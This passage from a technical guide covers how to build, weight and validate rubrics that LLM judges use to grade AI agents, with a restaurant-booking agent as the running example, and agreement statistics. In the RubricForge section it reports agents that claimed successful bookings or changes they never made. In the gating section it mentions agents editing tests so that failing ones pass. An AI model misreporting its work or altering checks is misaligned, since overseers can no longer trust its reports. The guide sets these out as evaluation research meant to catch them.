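Removing criteria with negative weights could harm a restaurant. Guests dislike hearing that their party is too large, so "declines parties of more than eight" may well correlate with low ratings. The method would then delete a rule the restaurant needs its agent to follow. The team should either collect ratings from staff as well or exempt written rules from the regression.

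### Criteria from known outcomes

For some tasks, a program can check whether the agent succeeded. RubricForge, the method in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, uses the results of these checks to improve a rubric's wording, so that the rubric works later when no such check is available.

Let $\rho$ be the text of the rubric, $\hat p_\rho(i)$ the judge's pass or fail verdict on run $i$ when it follows that text, and $y_i$ the true result. The method looks for the text with the highest agreement over a set $D$ of labelled runs:

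$$A(\rho;D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat p_\rho(i)=y_i\right].$$

The judge model itself never changes. The search proceeds by trial and error:

1. It starts from a general rubric, the same one that the G-Eval judge uses.
2. The judge grades four runs from the building set.
3. A model reads the runs that the judge got wrong, along with their true results, and rewrites the rubric. It must describe evidence that a reader can see in the run.
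4. The judge tries the new text on the 26 selection runs, and promising versions go into a pool.
5. The search picks a version from the pool and repeats these steps, for about 200 gradings in total. The version with the highest agreement on the selection runs becomes the final rubric.

On τ-bench, the winning rubric matched 20 of the 26 selection results. It has five criteria: authenticating the customer, verifying the order, fulfilling the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, using tools without errors, and communicating clearly.

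As the earlier comparison with G-Eval showed, false passes on the test runs fell from nine to six. The paper describes the new false-pass rate of 0.115 as roughly half the old rate of 0.173, but the reduction is one third. The two judges disagreed only on those three runs. If they were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same judge one time in four, so the gain in agreement is not statistically significant ($p = 0.248$). The paper treats the lower false-pass rate as a firmer result than the gain in agreement, but both come from the same three runs. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 would take at least six disagreements, all favouring the same judge.

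All three runs come from the airline tasks, and in each the agent sounded as if it had succeeded. In one, it described the savings from downgrading some tickets but never made the change. In another, it told the customer that a certificate was immediately available without verifying the order. In the third, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amounts did not add up, but the agent reported a successful booking. A good rubric should catch failures like these. For the payment error, though, the judge cited authentication as the main criterion. Its verdict was right, but a developer who relied on its explanation would have started looking for the problem in the wrong place.

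The researchers also removed the criteria one at a time. Without "fulfilling the request" there was one more false pass, and without "using tools" there was one fewer. Removing any of the other three changed none of the reported results.

The objective is a bigger problem. Only 4 of the 26 selection runs were successes, so a rubric that made the judge fail every run would have agreed with 22 of the 26 results, two more than the winning rubric. A better search might have found that rubric. One remedy is to maximise the average of the share of correct runs passed and the share of flawed runs caught. On the test runs, this average is 54% for RubricForge, 51% for the general rubric and 50% for failing everything.

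Results were mixed on WebShop, a simulated online store. RubricForge's rubric wrongly passed 22 of the 47 failed runs, and the general rubric wrongly passed 23. RubricForge's rubric ranked runs somewhat better, but its scores were further from the true ones. The judge on both benchmarks was a small, 7-billion-parameter model. Microsoft advises against using even GPT-4o-mini to apply a rubric, so we can infer little from the experiment about how the method would work with a current judge.

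When the researchers pasted four labelled runs into the general rubric instead of rewriting it, false passes rose from 9 to 17. Examples improved the criteria in AutoLibra, but those were short descriptions of a behaviour, each attached to the criterion it illustrated. The results may differ because the judge here had to infer what the four runs had in common, though the models and tasks also differed.

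A rubric fitted to known outcomes can capture only what the outcome check measures. If the restaurant's check counts every booking in the database as a success, the search will favour a rubric that passes the booking for the party of 12.

### Criteria from a model's draft

A model can also write criteria without comments, ratings or outcomes. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) gives a model a description of the task, and the model works out what success requires, groups the requirements into five criteria, weights them, and describes what each score from 1 to 5 looks like. For fixing software issues, the criteria were understanding the issue, navigating the code, correctness, test coverage, and keeping the change small. The same rubric then applies to every run of that type of task.

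Code checks that the criteria have sufficiently different names, that the weights add up to 1, and that every score has a description. If a draft fails, the model tries once more, and after a second failure the system uses a standard template for the domain. These checks find badly formed rubrics but can't detect a criterion that is wrong or missing.

Microsoft's generator drafts rubrics from an agent's instructions or reference documents, and gives each criterion a short name, a description and a weight. For every task, one criterion gets a weight of 8 to 10 and the others get 1 to 6. In the reservation rubric, recognising what the guest wants has a weight of 9 and enforcing the restaurant's rules has a weight of 5. No human ratings support these numbers. Users can edit every weight, and a restaurant that has had to turn away a party of 12 at the door might well reverse these two.

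The rubric also has a "general quality" criterion for anything important that the others don't cover. The judge scores it on every run, even when other criteria don't apply. This lets the judge record faults that nobody anticipated, but the criterion is so vague that two judges could easily interpret it differently.

Past runs can reveal criteria that a rubric drafted only from the agent's instructions would miss. In *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents with rubrics, a model first writes criteria from the agent's instructions, then reads a complete run and writes new ones. The prompt for the second step has to explain some oddities of the agent's environment. For example, calling the "complete task" tool does not end the task, so a short closing message afterwards is normal. Without this explanation, the model could mistake the message for an error and write a criterion against it.

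### How drafts compare with human-written criteria

Experts who read model drafts tend to like them. Ding had five experts rate rubrics for 60 agent tasks on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rubric | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (helpfulness, safety, fluency) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Hand-written template for the domain | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Model draft for the task | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
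| Expert rubric for the task | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The drafts sometimes missed specialised criteria, such as how an agent deals with a CAPTCHA or with limits on how often it may call a service. Even so, on web tasks the judge's correlation with human rankings rose from 0.51 with generic criteria to 0.65 with the hand-written template and 0.72 with criteria drafted for the task. Two thirds of that improvement came from the template, which a person can write once for a whole domain.

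People can easily approve a plausible list without noticing what it lacks, so a stricter test is to have them write their own criteria and then compare the lists. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) reports this comparison for five models and four collections of generated text. The models usually wrote five to eight criteria. Averaged over models and prompts, the share that matched a human criterion was 88% and 86% for two collections of chat responses, 68% for summaries of biomedical papers and 55% for summaries of news articles. Showing the model good and bad outputs raised this share for some models and lowered it for others.

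That share doesn't count the human criteria that a draft left out. A draft containing only "is fluent" could score 100%. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the omissions too. Experts wrote 2 to 10 essential requirements for each of 1,147 instructions, without seeing any responses. Five drafting methods recovered only 26% to 54% of these requirements, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they drafted matched none of them. Some of the unmatched criteria may be reasonable, since the experts listed only essentials. The method that recovered the most had an advantage because it starts from general criteria that people wrote.

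The researchers then had judges choose the better of two responses, with no rubric, with a rubric the judge drafted itself, or with the experts' rubric. These are the results for three of the seven models:

| Judge | No rubric | Own draft | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 39% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 60% | 83% |

Across all seven models, the experts' rubrics beat the drafts by 22 to 28 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues chose hard cases, including many pairs in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary work. The test also used single responses rather than agent runs.

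*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, warns that a poor rubric can be worse than none. On average, all seven models in this experiment still did better with their own draft than without one, though six gained less than seven points. But some individual drafts reversed the verdict. One user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings, without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's draft checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that assumed 3% and failed the one that asked.

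The same thing could happen when a guest asks for a table on Saturday without giving a time. If the draft includes "completes the booking", an agent that makes up a time will score higher than one that asks. Unwritten requirements also caused trouble in Ding's experiments, where Ding attributed 28% of 50 disagreements between the judge and people to domain conventions that the task description didn't mention.

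Producing more drafts doesn't solve this. GPT-4o-mini was right on 48.0% of pairs with four drafted rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% regardless of the number of drafts, but reached 75% with just two of the experts' criteria. Giving a model human-written rubrics for similar questions isn't enough either. In *RubricRAG* (2026), this brought the drafts closer to human rubrics in wording, but not in meaning.

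Testing a draft rubric against actual responses works better. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. A model then writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric might fail to penalise. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, lists their defects, and any defect that the rubric misses becomes a new criterion. The method also looks for gaps in responses written to satisfy every criterion. Finally, it deletes criteria that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

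The researchers ranked eight new responses to each task with the generated rubric and again with an expert's. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.36 for the first drafts, 0.41 after one round of changes and 0.43 after two. Adding the defects of the deliberately bad responses produced the largest single gain. The final 0.43 was the best of the six methods they compared, but the two rankings still put many responses in a different order, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubric.

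All these comparisons use the human rubric as the standard, but human rubrics aren't always good enough for that. While preparing their data, Tkachenko and colleagues found that expert-written answers to medical questions did not score highly under the experts' own rubrics. They also left out a whole set of chemistry tasks because the human criteria were vague or inconsistent. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), rubrics made by extracting and merging points from finished research reports won 70% of their comparisons with other rubrics, while model-drafted rubrics won 40% and human-written ones 28%. Finished work apparently contains requirements that neither people nor models think of in advance, which is a good reason to derive criteria from runs.

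### Human effort and typical errors

The methods need very different amounts of human work. If each comment takes five minutes, commenting on 80 runs takes a little under seven hours. Ratings may require no extra work if users already leave them. RubricForge used 111 labelled runs to build and select its rubric. Those labels take almost no human work when code can check the outcome, but people would need more than nine hours to supply them at five minutes each. A draft takes minutes to produce, and most of the human effort goes into reviewing it.

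| Starting point | Work for people | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | About five minutes per run | Misses what commenters cannot see or seldom meet |
| Ratings | About 80 ratings | Keeps chance correlations; may drop rules that users dislike |
| Known outcomes | About 110 labels, free if code can check them | Copies the blind spots of the check; drifts towards failing everything when successes are rare |
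| A model's draft | A description of the task, then expert review | Adds unnecessary criteria; misses unwritten requirements |

The sources have different errors, so one can make up for another. The restaurant's instructions contain the limit of eight, so a draft will include it even if no guest in the sample tested it. The criterion "offers to split a large party" is more likely to come from a waiter's comment. Known outcomes can then show whether either criterion separates good runs from bad ones.

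It is safer for reviewers to write their notes on the runs before they see the six draft criteria, because they may otherwise fit every fault into that list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly warns that a ready-made judge, applied before anyone has read the runs, automates "someone else's taxonomy". Once the reviewers have compared their notes with the draft, they need to decide whether to keep the criteria that appear only in the draft. "Never books outside opening hours" should stay even if nobody in the sample asked for a table at 23:00, because it is one of the restaurant's rules. "Greets the guest by name" should go unless a run or a member of staff provides a reason to keep it.

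## Turning answers on separate criteria into one score

The restaurant needs a pass rule to turn the answers on its criteria into one result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists three options: a weighted score that must reach a threshold, a requirement that every grader pass the run, or a mix of the two. The choice can matter more than the wording of the criteria. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied two pass rules to the same set of answers from a judge. One rule passed 5.6% of the correct reports and the other passed 69.4%.

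### Weighted averages and thresholds

Microsoft's reservation rubric uses a weighted average. If $s_j$ is the score from 1 to 5 on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight, the run's score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{5\sum_j w_j},$$

and the run passes if $S$ is at least 0.5. The six weights add up to 31, so the highest possible weighted total is 155. The table shows Microsoft's two example runs and an invented one in which the agent breaks a rule but does everything else perfectly.

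| Criterion | Weight | Table for 4 | Party of 12 | Only a rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what the guest wants | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Using the tools correctly | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Enforcing the restaurant's rules | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gathering details | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Communicating clearly | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| General quality | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 146 | 55 | 135 |
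| Score | | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

The invented run passes easily. The party-of-12 run failed because the judge marked it down for the oversized booking under several criteria. If the judge had counted the booking only under the rules criterion, and the missing time only under gathering details, the run would have scored 0.79 and passed. Counting each fault once is good practice for measuring how common faults are, but under this pass rule it makes serious faults easier to outweigh.

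Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A run that scores 4 on everything gets 0.80, so any threshold high enough to fail the rule-breaking run also fails this one. The default threshold of 0.5 is also more lenient than it looks. It corresponds to an average mark of 2.5 out of 5, and the lowest possible score is 0.2, not 0, because the lowest mark is 1.

Changing the weights helps only if the change is drastic. When one criterion gets a 1 and the rest get a 5, the score falls below the threshold $t$ only if

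$$\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}>\frac{5}{4}(1-t).$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the criterion would need more than 62.5% of the total weight. If the restaurant swapped the weight for rules with the weight for recognising what the guest wants, the rule-breaking run would still score 0.77.

Both sums exclude criteria that don't apply to a run. If the judge wrongly decided that the rules didn't apply to the invented run, the run's score would rise from 0.87 to 1.

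A criterion's effect on the total score may also differ from its written weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that when judges return continuous scores, equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally even if the judge always tells good answers from bad. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another with the same weight. Meeting the first then adds four times as much to the total as meeting the second.

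Fine adjustments to the weights may not be worth much effort. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria fixed and compared four ways of weighting them, using two judges to choose the better of two responses. Accuracy was between 71% and 73%, and every alternative was less than two percentage points from the basic weighted average. But all four schemes were kinds of average, and choosing between two responses requires no pass threshold, so the result provides little evidence about whether a run with one serious fault will pass.

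### Requiring every criterion to pass

Under an all-must-pass rule, good work on one criterion can't make up for failing another. If $c_j$ is 1 when the run meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the run passes only if $\prod_j c_j=1$.

Harvey, a legal AI company, uses this rule in a benchmark with more than 75,000 criteria for over 1,200 tasks, or about 60 per task. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, a review of contracts for a fictional $458 million acquisition, that has 57 criteria and no partial credit. In the November results of Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. If each task had 60 criteria and the model's failures were independent, it would have passed only about 10%. The actual rate is probably higher because failures cluster in the harder tasks.

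A faulty criterion does much more damage when a run must pass every criterion than when scores are averaged. For the latest version, Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from a test set of 120 tasks. In an average over 60 equally weighted criteria, each would have lowered a run's score by less than two percentage points, but under the all-must-pass rule each made its task impossible to pass.

Small errors by the judge add up in the same way. If criterion $j$ wrongly fails a share $q_j$ of correct runs, and these errors are independent, then

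$$\text{correct passed}=\prod_j(1-q_j).$$

If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct runs, only $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of correct runs pass all ten, even though none of the criteria would look faulty on its own. With 60 such criteria, only 5% of correct runs would pass. For a ten-criterion rubric to pass 90% of correct runs, each criterion can wrongly fail only about 1% of them. Across 12 versions of their rubrics, Asgari and colleagues found that this formula predicted, to within two percentage points, the share of correct reports that passed.

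A more lenient rule allows at most one No, so a run passes if $\sum_j(1-c_j)\le 1$. With the same ten criteria, the share of correct runs passed rises to

$$0.95^{10}+10\times0.05\times0.95^{9}=91\%.$$

The disadvantage is that a real fault may also produce only one No. If only one criterion detects the fault, all-must-pass always fails the run, but "at most one No" fails it only if at least one of the other nine criteria also gets a No by mistake, which happens 37% of the time.

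Both rules are special cases of a weighted score with a threshold. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into automated tests, gives each yes/no criterion a weight and passes a task when the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a threshold $\tau$. If all the weights add up to 1, setting $\tau=1$ requires every criterion to pass. With ten equal weights, $\tau=0.9$ allows one criterion to fail. With unequal weights, missing any single criterion whose weight exceeds $1-\tau$ fails the task, so a team that raises its threshold may give some criteria a veto without noticing.

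### Criteria that should veto a pass

It is clearer to write the vetoes into the rule. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, do this for a benchmark of 100 software tasks, most of them graded by code. Each task has weighted criteria, and some tasks add one or both of two stricter kinds of condition. A failed gate sets the score to zero, and a failed blocker limits it to a cap $\kappa$, such as 0.60:

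$$S=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any gate fails,}\\ \min\left(\sum_j w_jc_j,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if no gate fails but a blocker does,}\\ \sum_j w_jc_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(Cognition's blockers, by contrast, work like these gates.) One gate requires the agent to leave the project's own tests unchanged, since it could otherwise make failing tests pass by editing them.

Blockers capped the scores of 7.8% of the 3,495 runs, and gates set the scores of 2.3% to zero. The strongest models lost the most points because they had earned the most credit. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 percentage points higher, but the models would have ranked in the same order. The effect on a single task could be much larger. On a task about cancelling queued jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

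Vrdoljak and colleagues kept partial credit because a strict pass/fail rule would have hidden most of the differences between weaker models. Four of the seven models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, which was enough to separate Gemini 3.8 Flash from the other three.

For the restaurant, the limit on party size should be a gate, since politeness can't make up for a booking the restaurant can't seat. Code should check it, because a grading mistake on a gate carries over in full to the final score. "Communicates clearly" would make a poor gate, since two reasonable judges could disagree about it. If the restaurant prefers a cap, the cap has to be below its pass threshold. With a cap of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.5, the rule-breaking run would drop from 0.87 to 0.60 and still pass.

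### How the criteria themselves make a rubric strict

Asgari and colleagues tested whether the judge or the rubric is responsible when too many good runs fail. They invented 12 cloud computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. For each system, they wrote six reports like those a security agent might produce, two correct and four flawed. Each flawed report missed a problem, invented one, placed one on the wrong resource or exaggerated the impact of one. The researchers therefore knew the right verdict on all 72 reports.

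One of the researchers wrote six criteria per system to fit the planted problems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve per system from the inventory alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the reports with each rubric in three formats:

| Correct reports passed | Yes/no list | One paragraph | Each criterion scored 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written criteria | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Generated criteria | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

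All six combinations caught every flawed report. Replacing Sonnet as the judge with Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 made little difference. With the yes/no lists, the three judges passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports under the hand-written criteria and at most 4.2% under the generated ones.

The generated criteria were strict because they required things that the task didn't. One required the report to recommend disabling anonymous access, although the agent's job was only to report problems. Adding criteria didn't make more correct reports fail when the criteria required only what a correct report already contained. As the hand-written list grew from two criteria to four and then six, it caught 52%, 74% and then 100% of flawed reports, and it passed 95.8% of correct ones each time. The first four generated criteria alone passed only 20.8% of correct reports.

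With no criteria, every judge passed every correct report. But Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a problem, because it had no instruction to check for completeness. The share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the criteria.

The choice of judge did matter when the rubric was a generic 1 to 5 scale for groundedness, completeness and usefulness. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%, because they differed in how readily they gave the top mark. When a 4 also counted, Sonnet passed 58.3% of the reports that had missed a problem. A restaurant that uses a scale like this should reset its threshold whenever it changes the judge.

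The comparison is biased towards the hand-written criteria because their author knew which flaws the reports would contain. In a larger set of 108 reports, 12 left out a real weakness that the author hadn't planned for, and the hand-written rubric passed all 12. All three judges came from the same model family, so judges from different companies might disagree more.

Human-labelled data give some support to the main result. Asgari and colleagues had Sonnet apply generic criteria written by Opus to 160 AI-written answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked unsupported claims.

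| Criteria | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

One criterion prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly supported, and more than half of the 40 faithful answers failed it. The human annotators had accepted light inference, which is often necessary to combine several passages into an answer. When the judge read the same ten criteria as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75% of faithful responses, probably because one doubtful point no longer failed the whole response. On a second collection, made up of conversation summaries, the judge passed 91% of correct summaries and caught 76% of flawed ones with no criteria, compared with 77% and 84% with ten.

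The jump from 5.6% to 69.4% came from another generated rubric, with about eight criteria per system, on the larger set of reports. Under all-must-pass it passed 2 of the 36 correct reports. Under "at most one No", with the judge's answers unchanged, it passed 25. Asgari and colleagues don't report how many more flawed reports would have passed. They do publish every answer for one system, with three correct reports and six flawed ones, under three other rubrics:

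| Rubric | All must pass: correct passed, flawed caught | At most one No: correct passed, flawed caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 3 of 3, 5 of 6 | 3 of 3, 1 of 6 |
| Generated, then corrected using labelled reports | 3 of 3, 6 of 6 | 3 of 3, 4 of 6 |
| Hand-written, then revised four times by a model | 0 of 3, 6 of 6 | 0 of 3, 6 of 6 |

The lenient rule, "at most one No", made the hand-written rubric ineffective because most flaws triggered only one criterion. It also didn't fix the model-revised rubric, because every correct report failed three unnecessary criteria. The rule works best when a correct run rarely gets more than one undeserved No and a real flaw triggers several criteria. If a team can find the unnecessary criterion, deleting it is better than excusing one failure on every run.

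### Why accuracy can favour a useless rubric

Teams often build calibration sets by planting flaws, so most of the examples are bad. If a share $f$ of the set is flawed, then

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-f)\times\text{correct passed}+f\times\text{flawed caught}.$$

The same two rubrics can therefore change places when the mix changes:

| Rubric | Correct passed | Flawed caught | Accuracy, 50% flawed | Accuracy, 90% flawed |
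|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 97.2% | 83.3% | 90% | 85% |
| Generated | 5.6% | 98.6% | 52% | 89% |

The generated rubric does barely better than chance on a balanced set, but it beats the hand-written one when more than about 86% of the set is flawed.

### Credit and blame for each criterion

The measures "correct passed" and "flawed caught" describe the whole rubric, but a team also needs to know which criteria to keep. Counting how often each criterion fails a run is misleading, because three criteria may all have caught the same fault. Asgari and colleagues divide the credit among the criteria using the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing a group's result among its members.

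Take one run that fails under all-must-pass, and let $F$ be the set of criteria that it failed. Start with an empty rubric, which passes everything, and add the criteria one at a time in random order. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first member of $F$ arrives. A criterion's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it causes that change. Criteria outside $F$ never cause it, and each member of $F$ is equally likely to arrive first, so

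$$\phi_j=\begin{cases}1/|F| & \text{if criterion } j \text{ is in } F,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A criterion's catch credit is the sum of these values over the flawed runs, and its false-fail blame is the sum over the correct runs. Across all criteria, the credit adds up to the number of flawed runs caught, and the blame adds up to the number of correct runs failed.

The paper works through an example with four criteria and five outputs:

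| Output | True label | Criteria failed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | flawed | A | 1 | | | |
| R2 | flawed | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |
| R3 | flawed | B, C, D | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| R4 | correct | D | | | | 1 |
| R5 | correct | none | | | | |
| Catch credit | | | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| False-fail blame | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The team has to keep criterion A, because it is the only one that catches R1. Deleting D would let the correct output R4 pass, and B and C would still catch R3. Deleting only B or only C would change no verdict. But R3 would pass if the team deleted B, C and D together, so the team should recalculate the values after each deletion.

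On the 108 security reports, the 72 hand-written criteria had a total blame of 1, while the 92 criteria of the generated rubric had a total blame of 34. A criterion with no credit may still be useful, because the calibration set may contain no run that tests it. Asgari and colleagues also use credit and blame to control how models revise a rubric, and they separately protect criteria that came from people or labels during revision.

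### Common faults in rubrics

Blame identifies a harmful criterion without explaining what is wrong with it. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, supply a list of possible explanations. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics in four rounds, a model proposed categories from their comments, and the experts revised these until no new faults appeared. The current list has nine, shown here with examples for the reservation agent:

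| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Replies appropriately", with no explanation of what that means |
| Ungrounded verification | "Gives the correct holiday hours", with no list of hours to check against |
| Several requirements in one | "Confirms the time, party size and phone number" as a single yes/no item |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the limit on party size |
| Rigid | Requires the exact words "Your table is booked" |
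| Redundant | "Writes clearly" and "is easy to understand" |
| Easy to game | "Mentions the restaurant's rules", whether or not the agent follows them |
| Misaligned | "Recommends a wine" |
| Badly weighted | Minor criteria can outweigh a broken rule |

An earlier version of the study found rigid or misaligned criteria in 63% of human-written rubrics and only 20% of model-written ones. In the security experiment, by contrast, the model's criteria were the overly demanding ones. But the human author there knew exactly what a correct report contained, which most rubric writers don't know.

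Bad weights are hard to notice by reading the criteria. When Qi and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to minor ones without changing the wording, 16 of their 17 general measures of rubric quality didn't detect the change. They then compared the weights in 60 human-written rubrics with ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 12 rubrics, the ratings varied too little to allow a comparison. In the other 48, the correlation between weight and necessity averaged only about 0.2, and in 10 of them it was negative, so less essential criteria tended to get more weight. The ratings came from GPT-5.5 playing five different experts, so some of these disagreements may be the model's mistakes.

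Their simplest test, which needs no ratings by a model, is to pick an essential requirement and calculate how much of the score a run keeps if it fails only that requirement. In Microsoft's reservation rubric, a run that gets the lowest mark on one criterion and full marks on the rest keeps between 77% and 95% of the maximum score, depending on the criterion, so no single failure is enough to fail a run at the default threshold.

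## Collecting human and model ratings and measuring their agreement

Once the restaurant has its criteria and pass rule, it can have people and a model judge rate the same runs. Suppose a waiter gives a run 2 out of 5 and the judge gives it 4. The difference may come from how they assessed the agent's work, but the waiter may also have used an older rubric, or read only the chat while the judge also read the tool calls. To compare their ratings, the team has to give both the same rubric and the same evidence, and each has to rate the run without seeing the other's rating.

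### How to collect ratings that can be compared

The evidence includes what the customer wanted, which a request often leaves unclear. For *HotelQuEST*, Hadad, Iskander and colleagues (2026) had people write 214 hotel searches to test search agents. For 73% of the searches, the writer added a note explaining what they meant. For example, a hotel for a solo traveller meant an affordable one in a safe neighbourhood. The judge saw these notes, but the agents did not. A human rater without the note could reasonably accept an expensive hotel that the judge marks down.

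Independence matters because raters who see each other's scores tend to converge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalyses SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts scored the summaries in two rounds, and in the second they could see each other's earlier scores. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some experts may have corrected real mistakes while others simply gave way to a colleague, and we can't tell these apart from the higher alpha. A team should therefore calculate agreement from the scores people gave before any discussion.

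A model's grade can sway a person in the same way, so the Copilot Studio Kit, a Microsoft toolkit for testing agents, hides it at first. In Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow*, the judge model grades every response from 1 to 5 and writes its reasons. The person then grades the responses without seeing the judge's grades or reasons, and must write a reason for each grade. Microsoft gives "Pretty good" as an example of a poor reason, because it names no criterion. After grading, the person opens the full view and compares their grades and reasons with the judge's.

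The person can also mark some responses as good or bad examples. A model then rewrites the rubric using the grades, reasons and examples, and the team runs the same tests again. Microsoft expects this to take several rounds and recommends eventually trying the rubric on new cases. The Kit compares the judge with one human grade per response, so a team that wants to measure agreement between people has to collect more grades.

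### Microsoft's alignment score

For a judge's grade $a$ and a human grade $h$ on the 1 to 5 scale, Microsoft defines

$$\text{alignment}=100\%\times\left(1-\frac{|a-h|}{4}\right)$$

and averages this over all the responses. It calls 90% or more excellent, 75–89% good, 60–74% fair and anything lower poor.

The worked example in the same reference guide defines alignment differently. It counts 24 exact matches in 30 responses and reports 80% alignment. If the other six grades were each one point off, the formula would give 95%, which would change the judge's label from "good" to "excellent".

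The thresholds for the bands are also low. If the human grades are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a judge that picks grades at random averages 60%, which counts as fair. If humans give half the responses a 4 and half a 5, a judge that gives everything a 5 scores 87.5%.

Microsoft also calculates a net bias, which is the number of responses the judge graded too high minus the number it graded too low, divided by the number of disagreements. If the judge graded five responses too high and one too low, the net bias is 4/6, or 0.67. Net bias shows the direction of the errors but not their size.

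### Agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of runs that two raters grade identically. Like Microsoft's score, it can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater handed out the same mix of grades at random. Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90 of 100 runs. They both pass 85 and both fail 5, so $p_o=0.90$. By chance they would agree on $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ of the runs, which makes $\kappa$ 0.44. A judge that passed all 100 runs would also agree with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

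On a scale from 1 to 5, this version treats a difference of one point as seriously as a difference of four. Weighted kappa uses a distance $d$ between grades, either $|a-h|$ (linear) or $(a-h)^2$ (quadratic):

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\text{average } d \text{ between two grades of the same run}}{\text{average } d \text{ between any judge grade and any human grade}}.$$

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, $\alpha=1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same run and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole collection, regardless of run or rater. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a restaurant where different staff rate different runs.

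The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between runs:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ captures how much raters differ in leniency. The version of the ICC that includes this term measures absolute agreement, while the consistency version omits it and so ignores those differences. An ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which version they used.

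Rank correlation ignores the scores themselves and compares only their order. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between run $i$'s rank in the judge's list and its rank in the person's, and there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation over $n$ runs is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

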